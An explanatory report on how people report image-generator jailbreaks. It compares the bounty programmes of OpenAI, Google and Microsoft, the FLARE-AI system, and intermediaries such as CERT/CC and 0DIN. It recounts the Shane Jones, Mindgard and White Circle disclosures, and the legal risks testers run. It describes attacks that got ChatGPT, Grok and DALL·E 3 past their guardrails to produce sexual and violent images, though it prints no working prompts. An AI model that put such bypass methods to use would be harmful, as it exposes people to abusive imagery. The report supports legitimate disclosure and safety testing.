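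In March, OpenAI (2026) added a public safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The program also excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they give a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them.

If a finder discovers that the party-invitation company's product skips its output classifier whenever a user requests a square picture, the company can fix that by turning the check back on. It has no equally simple fix for a new wording that confuses the classifier. OpenAI's exception seems more likely to cover the skipped check than the new wording, provided that the pictures could cause serious harm.

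The safety bounty covers ways to evade account suspensions or get past controls on automated use. A finder could therefore earn a reward for defeating the system that bans persistent jailbreakers, but not normally for a jailbreak itself. OpenAI also occasionally runs private bounties on particular harms, and researchers can apply to take part. The examples in its announcement concern biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, not images.

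Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, putting the AI rewards from its abuse and security programmes under one set of rules. The programme still excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. By the time of the launch, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

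Google directs people to report forbidden content through the feedback tools inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these tools record details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This helps because a finder may not know which version produced a picture. But the tools are less useful to someone who used Google's model through another company's product, such as Adobe's, where the feedback button may send the report to Adobe.

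Google's publication terms are unusually clear. The company asks finders for reasonable notice before they publish, and pays a reward only if they allow time for a fix. It doesn't try to control what they disclose, and Brown and Jaycox describe the approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Image jailbreaks don't qualify for a reward, so this condition gives Google little influence over when their finders publish. In 2024 Google planned to offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to measure their impact and identify duplicates.

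In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) launched an AI bounty with awards of up to $15,000 and listed Bing Image Creator among the eligible products. But the rules in force in May 2026 excluded content problems from payment, although Microsoft accepted reports of them through its researcher portal under the label "AI derived harm". Its severity guide for AI vulnerabilities also treats content separately.

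Microsoft's rules directed anyone who found a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. Finders often can't tell which company is at fault, so it is safest to report the problem to both. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling products built on other developers' models either forward relevant reports or name the models and direct finders to the right channel.

| Channel | Image jailbreaks | Payment | Response time and publication terms |
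|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content-report form | Accepted | None | No route to publication |
| OpenAI security bounty | Excluded unless they have a separate security impact | None for content alone | Has a route to publication; response time unconfirmed |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions for other flaws that cause direct harm and have a specific fix | Possible under an exception | Launch announcement gives neither |
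| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Excluded | None for jailbreaks; up to $20,000 for other flaws | No response time in the launch announcement; finders must allow time for a fix to earn a reward |
| Google in-product feedback | Accepted | None | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft AI bounty and researcher portal | Excluded from the bounty, accepted in the portal | None for content | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear what SpaceXAI, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs and Stability AI promise to people who report image jailbreaks. Across the wider industry, Piao and colleagues found that 40% of companies ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel, though only 8% of model developers lacked one.

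Companies also differ in how quickly they promise to respond. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response time, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies promised a response within 90 days, while others promised only to reply as soon as possible. Companies often change these terms, so a finder should check the current rules before relying on them. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025.

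Because of these exclusions, most companies don't reward reports of some harms that people often notice. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their study, but only 5% of companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The 41% figure probably overstates how large a share of AI incidents these problems make up, because news organisations are more likely to cover a shocking output than a technical weakness that a company quietly fixes.

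### Proposals for reporting every kind of flaw

Some researchers would avoid the argument over vulnerabilities by creating a process for reporting all AI flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that people improvise when they report harm from AI, while software security has an established process. They propose adapting that process to flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities.

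An event at DEF CON, a hacker convention, tested some of these ideas on language models in 2024. Participants received a detailed description of what the model was meant to do and which failures were in scope. They had to submit statistical evidence of a flaw, and an independent panel settled disputes between them and the people receiving the reports. Such a panel could be useful for image jailbreaks, because without one the developer alone decides whether a picture breaks its rules and how serious the failure is. The event showed that the process could work when everybody had agreed to take part, but commercial developers don't have to accept a panel's decision.

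*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, extends the proposal to general-purpose AI. It identifies three obstacles to reporting AI flaws. People are not used to reporting them, developers offer few channels for reports, and outside testers lack legal protection. The paper recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that can coordinate reports of flaws affecting several companies, and safe harbours for testers. The work on standard reports led to FLARE-AI, a reporting system that many of the same researchers released in July 2026.

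### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Before building the system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ones. Two belonged to OpenAI, one to Google and one to Anthropic. The others came from security organisations, incident databases, Mozilla's bounty programme and the OECD, whose framework is not yet a public form. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine who worked for AI developers or platforms and 14 who worked for universities.

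The survey identifies five design problems, including that finders have trouble discovering the channels and learning how they work. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, while nine offered a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. A finder who needs anonymity might therefore reveal their identity through one channel before learning that another accepts anonymous reports.

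It is also hard to tell what each reporting channel covers. OpenAI's channels can overlap, and Google's reward programme covered only three of the four categories of prompt attack defined in its rules. Organisations may also categorise harms differently. If one files a fake nude under privacy and another files it under sexual content, it is harder to combine their records or notice that several people have reported the same flaw.

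The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems. People reporting flaws wanted short forms, while the staff receiving the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Longer forms don't necessarily collect that detail. Developers said they needed the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and the finder's location, but of these, most forms had a standard field only for the model's name.

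Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors. Recipients of reports said they needed to know whether a finder had published the flaw or was about to, so they could deal with urgent cases first. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google collected that information.

Finders also lack guidance on CSAM, which can be illegal to possess or submit even as evidence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave such guidance on its form. Google's reward programme directs people to a separate channel for reporting illegal content.

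According to the survey's comparison, OpenAI's content-report form, the company's main channel for image jailbreaks, doesn't allow anonymous reports or offer a route to publication, coordination with other organisations or guidance on CSAM. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form offers coordination and a route to publication, but excludes most image jailbreaks. Most finders of image jailbreaks who follow OpenAI's rules therefore don't get these features of coordinated disclosure, which are available to finders of conventional security flaws.

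### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several recipients

FLARE-AI accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, so the finder doesn't have to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability before reporting it. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves CSAM. If the finder answers yes to the last question, the system doesn't accept the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

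The other two answers determine which questions follow. A person who found a way to produce clowns but knows of no harm would see questions about misuse and none about an incident. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The finder can add the success rate, steps for reproducing the flaw, and plans for publication. When the finder selects an AI product, the form also links to policies that the flaw might violate.

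FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw. Finders can change the selection or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a central collection of working jailbreaks.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described the site at launch as a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, which they did not name. The researchers had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Several of these had committed to connecting their systems, but helping to design the form did not oblige them to act on its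 reports.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* confirms a connection to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. A finder who wants to be sure that OpenAI or Google receives a jailbreak report should also use the developer's own channel.

If the same image jailbreak works on five generators, one report sent to all five developers could alert them and save the finder the time of filling in separate forms. But sharing a working prompt more widely increases the risk that it will leak. The finder could limit this risk by first sending every company a general description, then giving the prompt only to those whose products are affected.

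Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that the system could be useful, but warned that recipients might be flooded with reports, many of them not serious, and that such schemes need credible organisations behind them (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). A US bill introduced in June 2026 would address the need for credible organisations by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop reporting standards and run a central database of AI flaws.

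FLARE-AI could make the first concern worse by making reports easier to submit, though its standard format should help recipients sort them. The researchers have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. These tests couldn't show how developers would handle thousands of reports from the public.

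### What intermediaries can do

Finders can also go directly to organisations that coordinate reports, record incidents or pay for discoveries. The table compares four of them, based on the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined in 2025.

| Organisation | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
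| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents that somebody has already reported | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |

CERT/CC is the best channel for a flaw that affects several companies. A specialist AI team at Carnegie Mellon works with its staff to review reports that come through FLARE-AI. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director there, said people who report a flaw usually don't check whether other vendors' products share it. Coordinators can do that. But CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so the dispute over jailbreaks could also affect whether it accepts a case. A finder would have a stronger argument if the flaw affected many products or exposed real people to harm.

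The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes the AI Incident Database as a public record of harm and near-harm from AI. Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit cases, and editors review each one. The database mostly collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so it is useful for finding earlier failures of the same product. It is a poor place to report a jailbreak that the finder wants to keep private until the developer fixes it.

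AVID is also public, and its failure categories of security, ethics and performance cover biased or sexual images as well as conventional security flaws. Neither database coordinates repairs, so a finder should also tell the developer, normally before submitting to a database.

0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, pays researchers who find flaws in generative AI and coordinates with the affected companies. It may reward the kind of report that developers' own bounties exclude. It also publishes records of some cases, with dates and severity ratings.

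One such record, 0DIN's *OpenAI DALL-E3 Guardrail Jailbreak*, concerns sexual pictures from OpenAI's former image generator. It lists a disclosure date of 13 March 2025 and a publication date of 20 August 2025, 160 days later and well beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days. The public credit doesn't include the finder's name, although 0DIN's form didn't allow anonymous submission.

0DIN rated the flaw's severity as low and its social impact as minimal. The record's summary describes the pictures as sexually explicit, but its nudity scale places them at the lowest level, which covers abstract or highly stylised figures. A triage team would probably judge the urgency differently depending on which description it used. The record leaves out whether OpenAI fixed the flaw before publication, and DALL·E 3 remained available through the API for almost nine more months.

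## What happened when image jailbreaks were reported?

Developers publish where to send reports of jailbreaks, but seldom what they did about them. Three finders have given detailed public accounts: Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who reported a weakness in DALL·E 3; Mindgard, the British security firm that tested ChatGPT and Grok; and White Circle, the firm that built RISE. Most of the dates come from the finders, and most of the companies' answers come from statements to journalists.

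### Shane Jones, Microsoft and OpenAI

In December 2023, Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, whose image tool Designer used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. He had found a way past the model's guardrails on his own, according to a letter that GeekWire obtained.

On 1 December he told his managers, who instructed him to also file the problem in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The person handling the case replied the same day that the team monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for security threats, and that the problem didn't seem to affect either. They suggested that he send feedback through OpenAI's website, and Microsoft closed the case.

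Jones needed to reach the people responsible for Designer's filters, but the security team sent him to another company. Microsoft deployed Designer, and people could exploit a weakness in it whichever company had built the model. The answer makes sense from a team that protects computer networks, since a jailbreak of an image generator doesn't break into anyone's account.

Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and, by his account, heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging the board of OpenAI's non-profit to withdraw DALL·E 3. He told his managers about the post. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it immediately and would explain why later. Jones deleted it. He wrote that over the next month he repeatedly asked for the explanation and offered information that could help fix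 the flaw, but that the lawyers never contacted him.

He had given OpenAI five days. Software researchers often give developers 45 or 90 days before publishing the details of a weakness, but a call to withdraw a product does not have to include those details.

After AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online in late January 2024, Microsoft said it was unclear where they had come from, but that it had strengthened its safety systems as a precaution.

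On 30 January, Jones wrote to Washington State's attorney general, the state's two US senators and one of its representatives in Congress. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse that had worried him, and wrote that Microsoft had known about the weaknesses. He asked for a government system that employees could use to report AI risks without fear of retaliation.

Both companies answered through the press. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that Jones's techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. In response, Jones gave GeekWire the text of the reply that had closed his case and said nobody at Microsoft had yet contacted him to discuss his concerns. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received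 the report and found that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems".

Jones met US Senate staff in February. On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. By then his complaint had widened. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his warning to the FTC that Copilot Designer, as Microsoft now called the tool, could add harmful content to pictures when the user had asked for something harmless. One short, ordinary request sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He also listed violence, political bias, underage drinking and misuse of trademarks.

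Jones urged the board to take the tool off the market until it was safer. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and again pointed to its internal channels.

### What the record can settle about Jones's report

The public record is clearer about how Jones reported the problem than about whether he was right. If he quoted the closure message accurately, he used an internal channel before going public. Microsoft's later addition to its statement fits his account. The company said it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the problem concerned an OpenAI product. It also said that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback, but not when. The statements GeekWire quoted neither confirm nor deny that Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he remove his post.

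It is harder to tell whether the technique worked. Jones said it did and both companies said it didn't, but neither company's statement included test results or the date of the test. Microsoft strengthened its safety systems in January, before it publicly denied Jones's claim. A test after that change could have failed even if the technique had worked in December. If the technique worked only occasionally, a short test at any time could also have missed it.

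Jones and the companies may also have meant different things by "bypass". If a crafted request gets past the party-invitation product's prompt filter and the image model draws a clown, but the output classifier withholds the picture, an engineer could fairly report a weakness in the prompt filter while the company replies, also fairly, that nobody got past its safety system as a whole. Jones wrote about what DALL·E 3 could produce, whereas OpenAI distinguished the model from the extra safeguards in ChatGPT and the API in its statement.

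In March, Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer. OpenAI could therefore have been right about ChatGPT even if Microsoft's product was failing. This doesn't reconcile Jones's account with Microsoft's denial, which covered all of Microsoft's image tools. But the denial concerned only the techniques he had shared, so it did not address his later complaint that harmless requests, which involve no technique, produced harmful pictures.

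An independent test in early 2024 might have settled the matter. Nobody outside OpenAI can run one now, because the company has retired DALL·E 3.

### Mindgard's two reports on ChatGPT

Two years later, OpenAI gave Mindgard a much fuller answer. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that the firm discovered on 1 January 2026 that it could get ChatGPT to make sexualised pictures of invented and real people. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February.

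In the meantime, OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that making such pictures "should no longer be possible". It thanked the researchers for saying that they intended to publish, and gave them a statement to use. Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026) includes the statement, which describes the problem as a "bug" that OpenAI had moved quickly to fix.

This is close to coordinated disclosure among software researchers. OpenAI even used the software term "bug", although its 2024 bounty rules had not treated safety problems as discrete bugs.

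The fix was incomplete. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard changed its prompt after OpenAI announced the fix and still got worrying results. In June, Mindgard's researchers told the BBC that another method still worked, and made a new picture to demonstrate it. OpenAI may well have blocked the method in the original report, but it had told Mindgard that pictures of this type should no longer be possible, and Mindgard's evidence indicates that this was wrong. Neither company has published a test of how much harder it is to get such pictures since the fix.

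Mindgard's next report went less smoothly. In early May, the firm tested a popular prompt for getting strange pictures from ChatGPT and found that a small change made it produce graphic violence and sexual content. It sent its findings to OpenAI that month, but the researchers told the BBC that they received only an automated response. They believed that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block.

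The unaltered prompt was already public. On 8 June Android Authority reported that it also produced unsettling pictures in Google's Gemini, and asked both Google and OpenAI for statements. An embargo could still keep Mindgard's altered version secret, but anyone could try their own changes to the public prompt.

The BBC then contacted OpenAI, and its findings were public by 18 June. OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard replied that further small changes to the prompt still worked. OpenAI's answer was already in news reports on 18 June, so Malwarebytes can't be right that Mindgard published on 22 June and OpenAI answered the BBC afterwards.

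In July, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that a minor variation of the prompt had produced the same behaviour in a follow-up test. Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency, but OpenAI could also have retrained the model and still missed some variations.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the altered prompt, said some of the pictures had left him in tears. People who find ordinary software weaknesses seldom have to look at such images. The developer's staff may also have to look at the pictures when they check the report.

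### The same request on Grok

Mindgard found on 11 June that the prompt and its variations also worked on Grok. It emailed SpaceXAI's safety address on 12 June and received an automated response the same day. Mindgard published on 14 July, 32 days after its report, and its timeline lists no further contact with SpaceXAI.

SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios either. The company warns in Grok's terms of service that the product may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive or coarse language. The warning fits this case poorly, because Mindgard's prompt never explicitly asked for such content. It also leaves unclear whether SpaceXAI would consider the pictures a failure, since a company can warn customers about an output without permitting it. Someone who reports a jailbreak without knowing which pictures the company forbids will struggle to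 show that a guardrail failed.

It is also unclear whether SpaceXAI fixed anything. Grok may have refused by chance when Axios tried the prompt, or SpaceXAI may have made the prompt less likely to work. A reply from the company could have shown which explanation was right.

Mindgard described Grok's pictures as more stylised and ChatGPT's as more realistic and more degrading. Each developer would therefore need to judge the severity for itself, even though the prompt was the same.

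### White Circle's notice to developers

In White Circle's paper on RISE, Kharlapenko and colleagues write that they "coordinate with affected vendors before publication". They don't name the vendors, give dates, or describe any replies or fixes.

The affected vendors include at least OpenAI, Google and Leonardo.ai, because people confirmed that all three companies' systems produced forbidden pictures. Leonardo.ai is easy to overlook because the press concentrated on the larger companies. For example, Kern's (2026) headline on 15 October, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, named only OpenAI and Google. Yet White Circle's confirmed success rate during its search was far higher on Leonardo.ai than on the others.

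The researchers withheld their prompts, their strategies, the unsafe pictures, and the judging criteria for hate and suicide, which they considered easier to misuse. They planned to release the software for running the search and their criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. A developer could use that software to test its own generator without White Circle's help.

A developer would learn more from the withheld material. Given only the successful prompts, it could block those and miss others that the same strategy would produce. With the strategies, it could generate thousands of similar prompts and use them to retrain a filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't specify whether they gave the companies the prompts, the strategies or both, so outsiders can't judge how useful the notice was.

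Their description of the disclosure also covers only the systems in the paper. In October, Ars Technica reported White Circle's later results for newer OpenAI and Google models. The companies had replaced the models in the original tests, so the later results would have needed a new notice.

### How the outcomes compare

The second-to-last column gives the number of days between the report and the finder or the press making the problem public. For Jones, this is the time from his report to OpenAI to his LinkedIn post. Mindgard's May report has a range because no exact date is available.

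| Report | Sent to | Reply to the finder | Repair | Days until public | Were other developers told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, December 2023 | Microsoft, then OpenAI | Microsoft closed the case the same day; none from OpenAI, according to Jones | Both companies denied that the technique got past their filters | 5 | Microsoft says it passed his feedback to OpenAI |
| Mindgard, January 2026 | OpenAI | Thanks, and a statement for publication | OpenAI announced a fix, but a variation worked | 22 | Unconfirmed |
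| Mindgard, May 2026 | OpenAI | Automated, according to Mindgard | OpenAI added safeguards, but variations worked | 18 to 48 | SpaceXAI, on 12 June |
| Mindgard, June 2026 | SpaceXAI | Automated | Unconfirmed | 32 | Mindgard wrote that other models were affected, but didn't say whether it had told their developers |
| White Circle, 2026 | "Affected vendors" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, according to its paper |

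Mindgard's January report is the only one in the table that clearly led to a detailed answer and an announced fix before publication. Several things could explain why. The flaw let users make sexual pictures of real people, and Grok had just caused an international scandal by making such pictures. Mindgard had also told OpenAI that it planned to publish. OpenAI may also have found this flaw easier to fix, which would fit its description of the problem as a bug. One success isn't enough to show which of these mattered.

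The May report shows that a finder can't count on the same treatment twice. OpenAI had recently thanked Mindgard in public, yet this time Mindgard received an automated reply. Someone may still have read the report, and Mindgard itself thought OpenAI had tried to block the prompt. But a finder who hears nothing more can't tell whether the developer is working on the problem, has rejected the report or has lost it, which makes it hard to decide how long to wait.

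Press attention brought public answers from Microsoft and OpenAI, but not from SpaceXAI. The BBC's call may have prompted OpenAI's new safeguards in June, sped them up or only prompted OpenAI to announce them. The timing supports the first explanation, but OpenAI also had Mindgard's report from May and Android Authority's request for a statement. The company said that it had investigated a trend, not a report, and the prompt was popular enough for OpenAI to have noticed it without help.

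The press also helped by getting the companies to state their positions publicly. Without GeekWire's questions, the public would have had Jones's claim and no denial to compare it with. But press statements are a poor substitute for a reply to the person who reported the problem. Jones could have challenged OpenAI's finding in December if the company had told him what it had tested. Instead, he read the conclusion in the news, without the details he needed to check it.

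It was up to the finder to warn other developers. Mindgard audited the ChatGPT prompt in early May but found the problem in Grok only on 11 June, so SpaceXAI had less than a week's notice before the BBC's findings became public. The BBC withheld the prompt, which limited the risk. Mindgard later said the prompt worked on a variety of models, but its published timeline covers only SpaceXAI.

A coordinator could have handled this more systematically. A CERT/CC notice covers two jailbreaks of AI chat services and lists eight services affected by one of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral. Each jailbreak used the same wording to bypass guardrails on different companies' products. The notice concerns chat services generally, but it shows that CERT/CC has accepted jailbreaks as a problem worth coordinating, despite the dispute over whether they are vulnerabilities.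 Someone who finds an image jailbreak that works on several generators could cite the notice as a precedent.

Intermediaries can also keep a case out of the news. 0DIN (2025) published a DALL·E 3 record without naming the finder, who avoided the exposure that Jones faced. The public learned less, because the record contains no reply from OpenAI.

### The cases nobody hears about

These histories are a poor guide to how developers treat a typical report, because the public mostly hears about reports when the finder publicises them. A finder whose report leads to a quick repair may have no reason to write about it, so the public cases may make developers look less responsive than they are. But an ordinary user who gets an automated reply may give up, and that failure also goes unpublicised. Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of missing case is more common.

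The people who reported these jailbreaks are also unusual. Jones worked for one of the companies he criticised, so he could reach its managers directly, but speaking out put his job at risk. Mindgard and White Circle are security firms with staff to document a flaw and a commercial reason to publish it. Their position is very different from that of a woman who finds a fake nude of herself and fills in a content-report form. Reports like hers may well outnumber those from professional testers, but only the developers have the records that would show how many people received a reply and how often the reported method stopped working.

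## What legal risks do testers and employees run?

The most common penalty for testing an image generator seems to be a closed account. Lawsuits and prosecutions are rarer but more serious, particularly if the test produces a picture that is illegal to make. Employees who report a jailbreak in their own company's product may also risk their jobs.

### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with an image generator agrees to the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks. Under terms like these, a person who jailbreaks an image generator breaks the contract even if the resulting image is harmless and nobody else sees it. The company can then close the account, often without giving a reason or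 allowing an appeal, and could in principle sue.

The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Their evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do this work, so it can't show how many others the terms had deterred.

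The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a visual artist who has worked on major films. In late 2023 he found that Midjourney produced near-copies of film stills from brief requests. He then worked with Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, and in two weeks they generated hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games, some with requests that named neither the film nor the character.

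Marcus and Southen write in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2024) that Midjourney banned Southen without refunding his subscription after he reported his first results. Marcus wrote in an earlier post that the ban came the same day and that the company also wiped Southen's history. Southen opened more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunds. Shortly before Christmas, the company added a line to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to try to violate copyright.

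Marcus and Southen believe that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing supports them, but requests for copyrighted characters could also have led to a ban under ordinary enforcement, and Midjourney gave Southen no reason. The safe-harbour paper also cites the case, but Southen co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. He lost his accounts even though he exposed a missing guardrail more than he bypassed one, since many of his requests were plain ones that Midjourney didn't block.

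A banned tester can lose more than the subscription. Companies may block the person's credit card and email address, which makes it hard to return. A researcher may need the same account for other work, and can't check whether the developer has fixed the problem while banned.

The threat of a ban affects what people choose to test. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also suggest that fear of repercussions gives researchers a reason to study text instead of more provocative pictures. If so, image generators have probably had less outside scrutiny than their popularity justifies.

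### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Beyond banning a user, a developer could invoke two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, prohibits using a computer without authorisation or beyond what its owner has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Both allow private lawsuits, and serious violations can be crimes. Microsoft relied on both in its case against Storm-2139, the network that allegedly sold access to forbidden images.

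A tester who pays for an account and uses it under their own name is in a much stronger position. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who obtain information they are entitled to see don't exceed their authorised access just because their purpose is forbidden. A tester could argue that a forbidden prompt is similar, although according to the safe-harbour paper, attacks on AI models complicate the analysis. The argument is weaker for a tester who returns with a new account after a ban, as Southen did, because the company has withdrawn its permission.

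Section 1201 applies less obviously to image jailbreaks. A filter that blocks clowns controls what the model draws, and it is debatable whether it also controls access to a copyrighted work. But a tester may have to pay a lawyer to argue that it doesn't. OpenAI had already accused The New York Times of hacking over the newspaper's research into a text model, when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

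A 2022 US Justice Department policy reduces the risk of prosecution by telling federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. It doesn't stop a company from suing. Because the policy covers security research, a tester's protection could also depend on whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability, which is disputed.

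Researchers seeking clearer protection under copyright law petitioned the US Copyright Office for a temporary exemption to section 1201 of the DMCA. It would have covered people who investigate bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office considers such exemptions every three years and already had one for good-faith security research. In October 2024 it recommended against the new one, concluding that the obstacles the petitioners described, such as account bans, came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201. That reasoning offers some reassurance about the DMCA, but an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts. The next regular round is due in 2027.

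### When the test picture is a crime

A developer's promise not to sue a tester doesn't authorize the tester to commit a crime. In the UK, it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, as the government explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Good intentions often don't help because these offences depend on what a person did, not why. Under the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, people charged with distributing or showing such a picture can argue that they had a legitimate reason. The Act has no equivalent general defence for making one, although it has exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations. A tester who deliberately gets a generator to produce the picture could therefore commit an offence, even if they are trying to prevent others from doing the same.

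*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a divide between US and British law on AI-generated material. A tester in one country may use a generator whose servers are in another, so relying on the more lenient country's law would be risky.

As a result, most outsiders can't directly test for an image generator's gravest failure, producing child abuse images. They can test parts of the system, such as whether it blocks nude pictures of invented adults and whether its age classifier recognises fully clothed children. Suppose an output check blocks a picture only when one detector finds nudity and another finds a child. If the nudity detector misses 5% of its test pictures and the age detector misses 3%, the combined check would miss between 5% and 8% of abuse images, depending on how often both detectors fail on the same picture. This range assumes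 that the detectors work as well on abuse images as on the legal test pictures. The tests also wouldn't show how readily the model produces abuse images.

Someone who accidentally gets an image of child sexual abuse can't safely keep it or send it to the developer as evidence. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that the FLARE-AI reporting system could inadvertently spread this material, and the system rejects such reports. This protects the finder and the people who would have received the report, but the developer may learn about the failure later or not at all.

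### The UK's plan for authorised testers

Developers face the same legal problem when they test their own systems. In November 2025 David Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether AI can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. He added that developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

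The UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the plan would let technology companies and child-safety charities examine models before release, though some campaigners thought it did not go far enough.

Parliament included the plan in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June 2026. These sections allow a minister to create the defence through regulations and then authorise particular people to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, so they protect nobody until the minister acts. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it an offence to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. Hanson told the House of Lords that the conditions would be strict and that Parliament would have to approve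 the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

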